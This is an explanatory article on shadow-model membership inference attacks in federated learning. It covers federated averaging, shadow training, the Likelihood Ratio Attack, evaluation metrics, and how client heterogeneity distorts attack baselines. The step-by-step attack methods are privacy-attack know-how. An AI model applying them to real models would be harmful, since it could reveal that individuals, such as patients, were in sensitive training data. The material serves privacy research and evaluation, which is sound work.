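# Shadow-model membership inference in heterogeneous federated learning

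## How shadow-model attacks infer who was in the training data

Federated learning trains a machine-learning model on data that stays with its owners. The participants, called clients, may be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains on its own records and sends the result (usually model parameters, sometimes only predictions) to a server, which combines the results from all clients.

In a membership inference attack, an attacker tries to determine whether a given record was in a model's training set. The answer alone can do harm. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a model trained on the clinical records of patients with a particular disease. Anyone who learns that a person's record was in the training set may also learn that the person has the disease.

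Much of the research on membership inference attacks relies on shadow models, which are imitations of the target model that the attacker trains on records of their own choosing. Since the attacker knows which records went into each shadow model, they can compare how it behaves on its training records and on other records. The attacker then looks for the same differences in the target's behavior. This works to the extent that the shadow models resemble the target. In a federation the resemblance is often poor, because clients hold different data and may train different models.

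### One round of federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, gave federated learning its name and its standard algorithm, federated averaging. Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025), in *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, still list it as the most widely used way of combining clients' work. Training proceeds in rounds, and one round goes like this:

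1. The server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them the current parameters of the shared model.
2. Each of these clients continues training from those parameters on its own records, often for several passes over the data.
3. Each client sends its new parameters back.
4. The server takes a weighted average, in which a client with more records counts for more.

In symbols, if client $k$ returns parameters $w^k_{t+1}$ and holds $n_k$ of the $n$ records in play, the new shared model is

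$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w^k_{t+1}.$$

Three clients with 600, 300 and 100 records would enter the average with weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

Averaging parameters this way requires every client to train the same architecture, so that the parameters correspond one to one. It also helps if the clients start from the same parameter values. McMahan and colleagues averaged pairs of small digit-recognition models, each trained on 600 images. The average was a bad model when the two had started from different random values, but when they had started from the same values, it had a clearly lower loss on the full training set than either original model. This result supports sending clients a common starting model each round.

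McMahan and colleagues argued that an update can never contain more information than the raw data and will generally contain much less. But they noted that in a simple text model with one input per word, the non-zero entries of a gradient (the values used to adjust the parameters during training) reveal exactly which words the user typed.

### What each party can see

How much of this exchange an attacker can use depends on the attacker's role. Bai, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, distinguish insiders from outsiders. The server operator sees the most, because it receives each client's parameters separately in every round, and it can also alter the average before sending it back. A client receives only the averaged model, which mixes everyone's contributions, though a malicious client can upload manipulated parameters. An outsider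 eavesdropping on the network may intercept the shared model sent by the server, the model uploaded by a client, or both, but cannot alter them.

The attacker can also be an ordinary user of the finished model, who submits inputs and gets predictions back. Researchers call this black-box access, whereas an attacker with white-box access has the model's parameters. In federated averaging, both the server and the clients have white-box access to the shared model and to many of its earlier versions.

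The attacker's position also limits what the attacker can learn. Suppose several hospitals train a diagnostic model together. One attack establishes that a patient's record was somewhere in the combined training data, while a more specific one establishes which hospital held it, and so where the patient went for treatment. It is easier to identify the hospital from the server, where the hospitals' models are still separate. Without further information, a client who sees only averages of those models will struggle to attribute a record to one target client, meaning the client whose training data the attacker asks about.

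### Why training records look different

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) describes the attacker's task as a game. A challenger trains a model on a random sample from some population, then tosses a coin to choose between a record from the training set (a member) and a fresh record from the same population (a non-member). The attacker receives the record with its correct label, may query the model, and must guess whether the record is a member.

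Members and non-members should come from the same population. Otherwise, the attacker could succeed by noticing that a record was of an unfamiliar kind, without learning anything about what training did to the model.

A classifier outputs a probability for each class. Training adjusts its parameters to lower the loss, a penalty that shrinks as the probability of the correct class rises on the training records. Large networks have enough parameters to fit the oddities of individual records as well as general patterns, and the survey *Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning* (2021) attributes their ability to memorise training data to this spare capacity. As a result, a model is usually more confident and makes fewer mistakes on members than on comparable non-members.

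Overfitting, the gap between a model's performance on its training data and on new data, widens this difference. Shokri and colleagues used a Google service to train models on shopping histories, varying only the number of customer types that the model had to tell apart. With two types, the model was right on 99.9% of training records and 98.4% of new ones. Of the records that the attack flagged as members of the training data, 50.5% were members, compared with 50% for guessing. With a hundred types, the model's accuracy on new records fell to 65.9%, and 93.5% of the flagged records were members.

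Overfitting only partly explains how much a model leaks, though. In the same study, an Amazon-trained model was more overfitted than the Google one but leaked less. Carlini and colleagues found two image models with the same gap between training and test accuracy, one of which was a hundred times as vulnerable as the other.

The simplest attack flags every record on which the target model has a low loss, but records differ in difficulty. Any competent model will give a clear photograph of a ship a high probability of being a ship, whether or not that photograph was in its training set. The attacker therefore needs a baseline for interpreting the target's confidence, and uses shadow models to get one.

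### Shadow training, step by step

Shokri and colleagues designed their attack for someone with black-box access to the target. It has four steps.

1. **Collect auxiliary data.** The attacker needs records in the same format as the target's training data and with a similar distribution. Ideally these are real records from the same population. Failing that, the attacker can generate artificial ones, either from known statistics about each feature or by searching for inputs that the target classifies with high confidence.
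2. **Train shadow models on known splits.** For each shadow model the attacker draws a random training set and an equally large test set that does not overlap with it. The learning algorithm should be the target's own. If a commercial service produced the target, the attacker can simply use the same service.
3. **Label the outputs.** The attacker runs both sets through each shadow model and stores the predictions, marking them "in" for the training set and "out" for the test set.
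4. **Train an attack classifier.** This is an ordinary classifier whose input is a vector of predicted probabilities and whose output is a verdict, "in" or "out". Shokri and colleagues trained a separate one for each class, since the typical pattern of probabilities depends heavily on the true class of the record.

To attack a record, the attacker queries the target model with it and passes the prediction to the attack classifier for the record's class. Suppose the shadow models mostly gave cat pictures from their training sets a "cat" probability above 0.95, and other cat pictures between 0.6 and 0.9. If the target model gives a cat picture 0.97, it probably trained on that picture.

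The experiments used 10 to 100 shadow models, depending on the dataset, and none shared a training record with the target model. On the shopping data with a hundred customer types, the median precision across classes (the share of flagged records that were members) was 94% against the Google model and 74% against an Amazon model with default settings.

All of the attack classifier's labelled training examples come from the shadow models, and none from the target. Shokri and colleagues state that the method relies on similar models behaving similarly when trained on similar records.

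### How to score an attack

Most attacks output a score for each record, and the attacker flags as members all records above some threshold. A strict threshold produces few false alarms but misses many members, and a loose one does the reverse. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that the attacker flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that the attacker flags by mistake. Researchers summarise the trade-off in different ways:

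- **Accuracy** is the share of correct guesses, normally on a test set with equal numbers of members and non-members, so that guessing scores 50%.
- **AUC**, the area under the curve that plots TPR against FPR, equals the chance that a random member scores above a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5.
- **TPR at low FPR** is the share of members found when the threshold is so strict that only, say, 1% or 0.1% of non-members get flagged.

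These can rank the same two attacks in opposite orders. For example, suppose two attacks each score 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members. Attack A gives 100 members higher scores than all other records and ranks the remaining 1,900 at random. Attack B gives 400 non-members lower scores than all other records and ranks the remaining 1,600 at random.

| | Accuracy at the best threshold | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR |
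|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 55% | 0.55 | 10.9% |
| Attack B | 70% | 0.70 | 1.7% |

An FPR of 1% allows ten false alarms. Within that limit, attack A flags the 100 members it identifies with certainty and about nine more. Attack B ranks the records at the top of its list randomly, so it flags only about 17 members along with its ten false alarms. B has much better accuracy and AUC, but only A identifies any members with confidence.

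Attack B resembles a real result. Carlini and colleagues ran the low-loss attack on a model for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and got an accuracy of 60%. But among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which the attack ranks as most likely to be members, it was right only 48% of the time. It was right about all of the 1% with the highest loss, so it could reliably identify only non-members.

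Carlini and colleagues therefore argue for reporting TPR at low FPR. They count an attack as a privacy breach if it reliably identifies even a few people, but not if it only does slightly better than chance across everybody. False positives also matter more when members are rare. If 100 of 10,000 candidates are members, an attack with an FPR of 10% wrongly labels 990 non-members as members, however many of the 100 it finds. Accuracy and AUC measure how well an attack separates members from non-members on average, but an AUC of 0.55 could come from an attack that is weak on every member or from one that identifies a tenth of them with certainty.

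### The Likelihood Ratio Attack

Shokri and colleagues' shadow training learns one rule per class. Carlini and colleagues introduced the Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA), which builds a separate test for every record. It compares the target model's score on a record with the scores of models that trained on it and models that didn't, to see which group the target's score more closely resembles.

The score starts from $p$, the probability that a model assigns to the record's correct class. Raw probabilities are inconvenient, because they bunch up against 0 and 1. LiRA stretches them with the logit function:

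$$\phi(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

A probability of 0.5 becomes 0, 0.9 becomes about 2.2, 0.99 about 4.6 and 0.999 about 6.9. This makes it easier to measure differences between very confident predictions, which are hard to see on the original scale. Across many models, the stretched scores for one record follow a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) fairly well, while the probabilities and losses do not. The attacker can therefore describe the scores with a mean and a variance, and can estimate how rare an extreme score is without having observed one.

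In the full, "online" version, the attacker trains half of the shadow models with the record being tested and half without it, then fits one Gaussian to the "in" scores and another to the "out" scores. The attacker divides the likelihood of the target's score under the "in" Gaussian by its likelihood under the "out" Gaussian. A large ratio suggests that the record was in the training data. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test achieves a higher true-positive rate than this ratio at a given false-positive rate, provided the two distributions are right.

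The online version is expensive, since new queries mean training new models. The "offline" version trains all shadow models in advance and none of them on the record. It needs only the mean $\mu_{\text{out}}$ and variance $\sigma^2_{\text{out}}$ of the "out" scores, and computes

$$\Lambda = 1 - \Pr\left[Z > \phi(p_{\text{target}})\right], \qquad Z \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma^2_{\text{out}}).$$

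Here $Z$ is the score that a model not trained on the record would give it. If $Z$ is rarely as high as the target model's score, $\Lambda$ is close to 1 and the record is probably a member.

Two made-up records illustrate the comparison. The target gives each a probability of 0.99, so both have a score of about 4.6, and an attack that used only the target's loss could not tell them apart. For the hard record, the "out" scores have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, so a non-member would score 4.6 or higher only about once in 200 times, and $\Lambda$ is 0.995. For the easy record, the "out" scores have a mean of 4.5 and the same standard deviation, so 4.6 is ordinary for a non-member, and $\Lambda$ is 0.54.

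Carlini and colleagues compared LiRA with earlier attacks on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar set with a hundred classes. They trained 256 shadow models for the attacks that need them, on random halves of the dataset from which the target's training records also came:

| Attack | CIFAR-10: accuracy | CIFAR-10: TPR at 0.1% FPR | CIFAR-100: accuracy | CIFAR-100: TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
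| Low loss | 59.4% | 0.0% | 78.0% | 0.0% |
| Shadow training | 59.6% | 0.3% | 74.5% | 1.6% |
| LiRA (online) | 63.8% | 8.4% | 82.6% | 27.6% |

LiRA is only modestly more accurate than the other two attacks, but at a strict threshold it identifies members that they almost entirely miss. On CIFAR-10, the offline version identified 7.1% of members, slightly fewer than the online version's 8.4%, without having to retrain. Both versions also queried the target with shifted and mirrored copies of each image, because the target had trained on such copies too.

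Gains diminish beyond 64 shadow models. With fewer, the attack weakens quickly because a handful of scores is not enough to estimate a variance for each record, and pooling the variance over all records works better. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that researchers widely regard LiRA as the best black-box attack at very low false-positive rates. *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026) makes the same judgement, provided that the attacker has enough shadow models.

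### What the attacker has to assume

Both attacks need shadow models that behave like the target. In practice this comes down to four assumptions:

- **Same data distribution.** The auxiliary data come from the population that supplied the target's training set.
- **Same architecture.** Shadow models and target have the same type and size of network.
- **Same training procedure.** They also share the loss function, the optimiser, the number of passes over the data and so on.
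- **Similar dataset size.** Each shadow model trains on about as many records as the target did.

These assumptions are still common. In *Toward Efficient Inference Attacks*, Bai, Ye and colleagues (2025), who aimed to train shadow models more efficiently, write that existing attacks typically assume knowledge of the training algorithm, including the architecture, and an auxiliary dataset from the same distribution, and they assume the same. Assumptions about dataset size tend to be implicit in the experimental design. Shokri and colleagues gave target and shadow models training sets of equal size, and in the main CIFAR experiments of Carlini and colleagues, each model trained on half of the same dataset.

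These assumptions may be reasonable for a single model on a company's server. All of them are harder to meet in a federation, some more than others. Researchers sort the differences between clients into statistical, model, communication and device heterogeneity, a division that *Label Granularity Skew in Federated Learning with Hierarchical Image Classification* (2026) also uses. Differences in data and in models affect shadow models most directly.

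Statistical heterogeneity, or non-IID data, means that the clients' datasets do not all come from the same distribution. With label skew, clients hold the classes in different proportions, as when a children's hospital and a geriatric ward see different diagnoses. *Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2023) writes this as $P_i(y) \neq P_j(y)$, where $P_i(y)$ is the distribution of labels at client $i$. With feature skew, clients share the classes but their inputs look different. *Discovering Collaboration from Novelty* (2026) gives the example of handwritten characters from people with different writing styles. Clients may also label the same input differently, just as two radiologists might grade the same scan differently.

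The attacker therefore has no single population to draw from. Auxiliary data that match the average of all clients can still be wrong for the target client, and only that client can easily check, since even the server doesn't see a client's label proportions. Public data may not match any client. McMahan and colleagues remark that chat messages differ from Wikipedia, and that the photographs on people's phones probably differ from those on Flickr. They present this as a reason to use federated learning, but it also makes it harder to imitate a client with public data.

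The assumption that the attacker knows the target model's architecture holds almost automatically under plain federated averaging, because the server gives all participants the same network to train. It fails under model heterogeneity, where clients train models of different sizes or architectures, perhaps because a phone cannot run a model that a hospital's computer can. In federated distillation, clients share predictions on public data instead of parameters, so the other participants need not know the architecture of the target client's model.

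Even when clients share an architecture, the attacker does not see how the target model was trained. In federated averaging, a client that holds $n_k$ records and makes $E$ passes over them in batches of $B$ takes $E n_k / B$ steps per round. With five passes and batches of ten, a client with 50 records takes 25 steps and one with 5,000 takes 2,500. Unlike a model trained from start to finish on one dataset, the target model also restarts each round from an average that carries traces of other clients' data. To imitate this training faithfully, an attacker would have to simulate the other clients as well.

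Quantity skew means that clients hold very different amounts of data. McMahan and colleagues expected this because some people use an app far more than others. The server needs each client's dataset size, $n_k$, to weight the average, so its operator usually has this number and can size the shadow datasets to match, but another client generally can't.

Real federations probably combine several of these differences, as *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) points out, but experiments often isolate one. The usual method splits each class of an ordinary dataset among the clients in random shares. In an example from *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues, 2026), five clients receive 15%, 52%, 10%, 20% and 3% of the records of one class, and the experimenter then draws new shares for the next class. The shares come from a Dirichlet distribution,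 whose parameter (alpha in some papers, beta in others) sets the skew; smaller values produce more skew.

The alternative is a natural split, in which each client is a real hospital, device or writer. Nguyen and colleagues recommend natural splits where possible. A Dirichlet split mainly varies the label proportions across clients and leaves out many other properties of real client populations, such as the long tail of very small clients. An attack that still works at a small Dirichlet parameter has passed a test of label skew, but its performance under feature skew is still unknown.

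### An early attack on a federation

*Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning* (Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr, 2018) provided the best-known early evidence that federated training leaks membership. Its attack uses white-box access to measure the gradient of the loss on a record. Training pushes this gradient towards zero on training records, so a small gradient suggests membership. In a federation, the attacker can measure the gradient at several points during training. An attack classifier combines these gradients with the model's outputs and losses.

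In federations of four clients, an attacker who only observed from the server reached 85.1% accuracy on CIFAR-100 with AlexNet, an older image network. A client who only observed reached 73.1%. On Texas hospital discharge records, the server attacker reached 66.4% and the client attacker 62.4%. The client attacker's accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 89.0% with two participants to 67.2% with five, because each client's contribution makes up less of the average as the federation grows.

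Active attackers did better. They can alter the parameters to raise the loss on a record. If the target client holds that record, it sharply lowers the loss again the next time it trains. A server that did this while also withholding other clients' updates from the target reached 92.1%.

These figures are accuracies, so they do not show how many members an attacker could identify with few false positives. The attacker in these experiments also did not need shadow models. Nasr and colleagues trained the attack classifier on records that the attacker already knew to be members, half of a client's training set in each case. Bai and colleagues note in their survey of federated attacks that such knowledge may be hard to obtain where privacy rules are strict, as in medicine. The clients also did not differ systematically, since they all trained the same architecture on equally large datasets that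 the experimenters had picked uniformly at random.

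## Why a mismatched shadow model misjudges membership

When clients differ, an attacker may train shadow models on the wrong data or with the wrong architecture. These models misestimate how the target model scores records it was not trained on. How much this harms the attack depends largely on whether the error is the same for every record.

### What a reference score estimates

The attacker needs a baseline because an easy non-member and a hard member can both score highly. *On the Importance of Difficulty Calibration in Membership Inference Attacks* (2021) addresses this with difficulty calibration, which compares the target's score with the scores of typical models trained on the same data distribution. In the simple version that *Is Difficulty Calibration All We Need?* (2024) describes, the attacker subtracts the reference models' average score from the target's.

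A little notation shows what can go wrong. Write the target's score on a record $x$ as

$$s(x) = b(x) + m\,g(x) + \varepsilon.$$

Here $b(x)$ is the baseline, the average score that models like the target would give the record without having trained on it. The gain $g(x)$ is what training on the record adds, $m$ is 1 for members and 0 for non-members, and $\varepsilon$ is chance variation between training runs. The attacker wants to know $m$ but cannot observe $b(x)$, so they use an estimate $\hat b(x)$ from the reference models:

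$$s(x) - \hat b(x) = m\,g(x) + \left[\,b(x) - \hat b(x)\,\right] + \varepsilon.$$

The bracket is close to zero when the reference models match the target. Otherwise, the attacker cannot tell the error in the bracket from the effect of training. For example, a non-member whose baseline the attacker underestimates by 2 looks the same as a member with a gain of 2.

Without a reference, all of $b(x)$ stays in the score. A reference therefore helps as long as its errors vary less from record to record than difficulty does. If they vary more, the attacker would do better to use the target's raw score.

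There is some direct evidence that how well the attack works depends on the accuracy of this estimate. *Scalable Membership Inference Attacks via Quantile Regression* (Bertran, Tang and colleagues, 2023) compared three attacks by how accurately they predicted the upper end of the non-member scores. On every dataset, the attack with the best predictions was also the best at finding members. However, calibration can make the attack less accurate on individual records. *Is Difficulty Calibration All We Need?* reports that it sharply raises the scores of some non-members on which the target has a medium or large loss.

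### An error that is the same for every record

Suppose, for illustration, that the target's scores on non-members follow a bell curve with mean 3 and standard deviation 1, written $N(3,1)$, and its scores on members follow $N(5,1)$. The attacker is willing to flag 1% of non-members by mistake. Since 1% of a bell curve lies more than 2.33 standard deviations above its mean, an attacker with a correct reference sets the threshold at 5.33. About 37% of members score higher than that.

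If the reference mean is 2 too low, perhaps because the shadow models are less confident than the target on everything, the threshold drops to 3.33. The attacker then finds 95% of members but also flags 37% of non-members, while believing that the rate is 1%. If the reference mean is instead 2 too high, the threshold rises to 7.33. False alarms almost disappear, but the attacker finds only about 1% of members.

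None of this changes the order of the records. The attacker has subtracted the same wrong number from every score, so a member that outscored a non-member still does. AUC depends only on this order and stays where it was. For two bell curves it has a simple formula, which Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation*, use to measure vulnerability:

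$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\text{gap between the two means}}{\sqrt{\text{sum of the two variances}}}\right) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{5-3}{\sqrt{1+1}}\right) \approx 0.92,$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve below $z$. A researcher who knows the true memberships can also move the threshold until it flags exactly 1% of non-members, and will then find 37% of members with any of the three references. Published figures for TPR at low FPR usually come from this kind of adjustment, so they hide a uniform error completely.

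A real attacker has no such labels. *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) suggests setting aside some shadow models as practice targets, attacking them with the rest, and reusing the threshold that worked on the real target. This works only if nearly the same threshold suits both the practice targets and the real one.

*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* tested such borrowed thresholds with shadow models that shared the target's data distribution and architecture. The intended FPR on CIFAR-10 was 0.001%. The actual FPR averaged 0.002% against heavily overfitted models and 0.033% against models trained with standard measures against overfitting, with a standard deviation of 0.466% across targets in the latter case. If a tenth of the candidates were members, the share of flagged records that were members fell from 99.5% for the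 overfitted models to 90.9% for the others. Thresholds can therefore miss the intended FPR even without any difference between clients, and a mismatch adds to the problem.

A uniform error leaves the ranking unchanged under plain subtraction, but offline LiRA divides the difference by the spread of each record's reference scores. An error of 2 then counts as 4 standard deviations for a record with a spread of 0.5, and as 1 for a record with a spread of 2. Records on which the reference models agree closely therefore move furthest in the ranking. If the attacker uses one spread for all records, the error does not change the ranking.

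### Errors that differ between records

The more lasting kind of harm appears if we split the illustration's records into two equally large classes, A and B. In both classes, the target still scores non-members at $N(3,1)$ and members at $N(5,1)$, but the reference mean is 2 too low for class A and 2 too high for class B. After subtraction, non-members in class A average 2 and members in class B average 0, so a typical non-member in A now scores higher than a typical member in B. The AUC falls from 0.92 to 0.73.

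Adjusting the threshold no longer fixes this. A single threshold that flags 1% of all non-members finds 24% of members, down from 37%, and almost all the members it finds are in class A. It also flags 2% of class A's non-members and almost none of class B's. Jälkö and colleagues prove that the FPR of a pooled test is the average of the rates for individual records, which may differ widely. With correct reference means and spreads, offline LiRA gives every record the same rate, but errors in those means and spreads make the rates unequal.

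Ranking the records separately within each class would restore the AUC of 0.92 for each class, but this doesn't work when the error differs from record to record. Suppose the reference errors are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, independently of membership. The AUC is then 0.74, almost the same as with two classes, but at a true FPR of 1% the attacker finds only 8% of members. The table lists these hypothetical cases.

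| Reference mean | Non-members flagged at the nominal 1% threshold | Members found at that threshold | AUC | Members found at a true 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1% | 37% | 0.92 | 37% |
| 2 too low for all records | 37% | 95% | 0.92 | 37% |
| 2 too high for all records | under 0.001% | 1% | 0.92 | 37% |
| 2 too low for class A, 2 too high for class B | 19% | 48% | 0.73 | 24% |
| Random error per record, standard deviation 2 | 15% | 44% | 0.74 | 8% |

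In the last two cases the attacker would have done better without a reference model, because every record in this example is equally difficult. Reference models are worth training because real records vary in difficulty.

### Where uneven errors come from

**Label skew.** A classifier trained mostly on a few classes favours them, even on images of other classes. In *Unveiling Client Privacy Leakage from Public Dataset Usage in Federated Distillation*, Shi, Ouyang and Wang (2025) trained a model on a skewed sample of CIFAR-10 in which cats and trucks were the largest classes. On pictures of horses, the model gave "horse" an average probability of 0.57, "cat" 0.22 and "truck" 0.07.

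For an attacker with balanced shadow data, this produces the two-class example. On the client's common classes, the target is more confident than the reference models, even on records it never saw, so non-members look like members. On the client's rare classes, the target is less confident than the reference models, so members look like non-members. Shi and colleagues say calibration works less well for clients with very uneven labels because of this overconfidence on common classes.

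The extreme case is a class for which the attacker has no data. In *Membership Inference Attacks for Unseen Classes*, Thaker, Kale and colleagues (2025) trained 16 shadow models on data with one class removed, then ran offline LiRA on records of that class. A model that has never seen a class gives it a probability near zero, so almost any confidence from the target model looks like evidence of training. On CIFAR-100, with its classes merged into 20 groups, the attack found 1.4% of members at an FPR of 1%, where guessing would find 1%. Thaker and colleagues attribute this weak result to the many false positives, but all the test records came from the missing class, so an error common to the whole class could not have changed their ranking. The attack had probably also lost its information about which records within the class were easy to classify.

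**Feature shift.** Suppose one hospital's scanner produces grainier images than other hospitals' scanners. The hospital's own model has learned to handle them, but shadow models trained on sharper images have not. The reference scores will then be too low for all of this hospital's images, whether or not its model trained on them, and may be too high for images from elsewhere. An attacker can therefore mistake an image that resembles the hospital's data for one that was in its training set. Whether a test exposes this mistake depends on where the test's non-members come from.

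Differences in labelling have an even more selective effect. If the target client's radiologists grade borderline scans as "severe" and the attacker's grade them as "moderate", the two sets of models will disagree only on those scans. The baseline will be wrong only for those records, so correcting the average error would barely help.

**Capacity and architecture.** Large networks can be more confident than small ones, and they have more room to memorise unusual records. The difference in confidence would be harmless if it raised every score by the same amount, but it may well multiply the scores instead. For example, if the target's scores on non-members are 1.5 times those of the reference models, a hard non-member with a reference score of 2 gets 3 from the target, an excess of 1. An easy one with a reference score of 6 gets 9, an excess of 3. If training adds 2 to a member's score, a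 hard member with a reference score of 2 also has an excess of 3, so the attacker can't distinguish it from the easy non-member, although calibration is meant to prevent this confusion.

Memorisation matters more for the gain $g(x)$. A small shadow model may learn little from an unusual record that a large target memorises, so an attacker who uses shadow models to estimate the "in" scores will underestimate the gain. How much this weakens the attack depends on how different the networks are. Bertran and colleagues found that LiRA performs almost as well when the shadow and target networks differ but belong to the same family, and may perform much worse when they belong to different families.

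In federated averaging, the shared model also causes uneven errors. Other clients help train it, so the target's baseline on a record depends partly on whether those clients hold similar records.

### Errors in the spread

A per-record test also depends on the estimated spread of the reference scores, and an error in that estimate moves the threshold just as an error in the mean does. If the true standard deviation is 1 and the attacker estimates 0.71, the threshold in the illustration falls from 5.33 to 4.64 and the test flags 5% of non-members instead of 1%. If the attacker estimates 2, the threshold rises to 7.65 and the test finds 0.4% of members. The shift is larger at stricter thresholds, because the attacker multiplies the estimated spread by a larger number.

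The figure of 0.71 comes from a common experimental design in which each shadow model is trained on a random half of one fixed dataset. These models share many training records, so their scores vary less than those of models with independent training sets. Jälkö and colleagues show that the part of the variance due to the choice of training records is multiplied by about $1 - N/N_+$, where $N$ is the size of each training set and $N_+$ the size of the pool. With halves, this variance is half as large and the corresponding standard deviation 0.71 times as large. In the illustration, this would raise the estimated AUC from 0.92 to 0.98 if all variation came from the choice of records. Such experiments don't reveal the problem because the target normally comes from the same pool as the shadow models' data. An outside attacker facing a real client wouldn't have access to that pool.

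The opposite error is just as plausible in a federation. An attacker who does not know the target client's label proportions might train shadow models on many different mixtures. This reflects the attacker's uncertainty, but it widens the reference distribution. If the unknown mixture adds variation with a standard deviation of 2 to the illustration, the total standard deviation becomes $\sqrt{1^2 + 2^2} \approx 2.24$ and the threshold becomes 8.2. For a client whose scores follow $N(3,1)$ and $N(5,1)$, the attacker would identify fewer than one in a thousand members.

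Shadow models can vary too much even when their data match. In *Imitative Membership Inference Attack*, Du, Chen and colleagues attribute this to ordinary shadow training, which ignores the particular target under attack. They plotted scores for individual CIFAR-100 images and found wide "in" and "out" distributions that overlapped heavily, especially for images that are hard to attack. The paper's full version (2025) adds that bell curves fitted to shadow scores differ noticeably from the target's scores.

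One precaution is to use a single spread for all records. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, a single spread found 9.1% of members at an FPR of 0.1% against overfitted CIFAR-10 models, compared with 10.3% for separate spreads. Against the better-regularised models, it found 3.5%, compared with 2.7%. So even with 256 matched shadow models, the noise from estimating a spread for every record can outweigh the benefit.

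### Learned classifiers and per-record tests go wrong differently

Shokri and colleagues' attack classifier applies one rule per class and has no baseline for individual records. Suppose it has learned to flag cat pictures with a "cat" probability above 0.95. If a client holds mostly cat pictures, its model may give nearly all cat pictures a probability of 0.97, and the classifier will flag them all. If a client holds few, the classifier may flag none.

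An attack classifier that uses a single confidence score therefore tends to make mistakes that affect whole classes at a time. If it treats higher confidence as stronger evidence of membership, it will still rank the records within a class as the target does, however bad the shadow models are. But it will ignore differences in difficulty between records even when the shadow models are good. A classifier that takes the full list of probabilities can also make less predictable mistakes, since a client with skewed data may produce combinations that rarely occurred in the attacker's training examples, such as a horse picture with a high runner-up probability for "cat".

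LiRA has the reverse weakness. Its separate baselines let it recognise a hard member with an unremarkable score, but each baseline has its own error. Two cat pictures with the same probability under the target model can get opposite verdicts because the shadow models happened to give one of them a low probability. LiRA also relies on the far tail of a fitted bell curve, where small errors matter most. In the illustration, a reference mean that is 2 too low gives an average non-member $\Lambda = 0.98$.

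Known non-members from the target client's population would help with both. A few per class could reveal a class-wide error, but handling errors that differ from record to record requires a better reference or a model that predicts the baseline from the record. Checking only the overall false positive rate is not enough because, as Bertran and colleagues note, a test can have the right rate over all records and the wrong one within each group.

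### A low score can mean a bad attack or a model that leaks less

So far the target has leaked the same amount in every version of the illustration, and only the attacker's reference has changed. But an attack can also score poorly because training left little trace. Random errors with a standard deviation of 2 reduced the AUC to 0.74 in the earlier case. An attack with a perfect reference has the same AUC against a second target whose members score only 0.89 higher than non-members on average, and it finds 8% of members at an FPR of 1%. The two attacks have the same TPR at every FPR, so no metric based on those rates can tell them apart.

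An attacker with better shadow data could find 37% of the first target's members, but no attacker who relies on this score can find more than 8% of the second's.

Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Impact of Uncertainty and Calibration on Likelihood-Ratio Membership Inference Attacks*, analyse this kind of ceiling. They assume that the attacker knows the "in" and "out" distributions exactly, and bound the attacker's advantage, which is TPR minus FPR:

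$$\text{TPR} - \text{FPR} \le \sqrt{D(f_{\text{out}}\,\|\,f_{\text{in}}) + D(f_{\text{in}}\,\|\,f_{\text{out}})}.$$

$D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. For two bell curves with the same spread, the right-hand side is the distance between their means in standard deviations. If training raises a score by a tenth of a standard deviation, the advantage cannot exceed 0.1. For the original illustration the bound is 2, which has no effect because an advantage never exceeds 1.

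In their model, the bound rises with the target's overconfidence on its training records. It falls when labels are inherently uncertain or when limited training data make predictions vary more. These factors depend on the target and its data, not on the attacker's shadow models.

*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* gives examples of both causes. When the researchers trained CIFAR-10 models with stronger measures against overfitting, online LiRA's TPR at an FPR of 0.1% fell from 10.3% to 2.7%. Fine-tuning a network already trained on other images reduced it to 0.5%. The attacker had matching shadow models each time, and the researchers set the thresholds using the target's true memberships, so a mismatched reference cannot explain the fall. The models leaked less through this score and were also slightly more accurate.

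But on the same models that gave online LiRA its 2.7%, offline LiRA had an AUC of 0.49, slightly worse than guessing, while online LiRA had an AUC of 0.66. Someone who had run only the offline attack and looked only at its AUC might have concluded that the models leaked no membership information.

In a heterogeneous federation, an attack can weaken both because the attacker's reference model is mismatched and because the target leaks less. Label skew gives a balanced reference model the wrong baseline. It can also reduce leakage on common classes, because if the target is already almost certain about every record of a class, training on one of them can add little. On rare classes leakage could instead rise, because a client with three examples may memorise all of them, though a badly matched attacker may still miss them. Shi and colleagues found that their attack on federated distillation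 weakened as label skew increased. They attributed this to high confidence on members and non-members alike, which is compatible with both causes.

An experimenter can distinguish a mismatched reference from a model that leaks less by repeating the attack with reference models trained on the target client's own distribution, leaving the target unchanged. Any improvement measures how much the mismatch had weakened the attack. The result with matched references is only a lower bound on leakage, since a different attack might find more. Counting false alarms separately for each class also helps. Rates of 37% in one class and almost zero in the other, as in the two-class example, suggest a mismatched reference, whereas a model that merely leaks less would show about 1% in both.

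## Experiments on single models that change the shadow data or architecture

Researchers can measure how much a mismatch weakens the attack most directly on a single target model, by changing the shadow models' data or architecture and keeping the target fixed. The results conflict. Some attacks worked almost as well when the shadow models were trained on unrelated data, while others dropped to chance.

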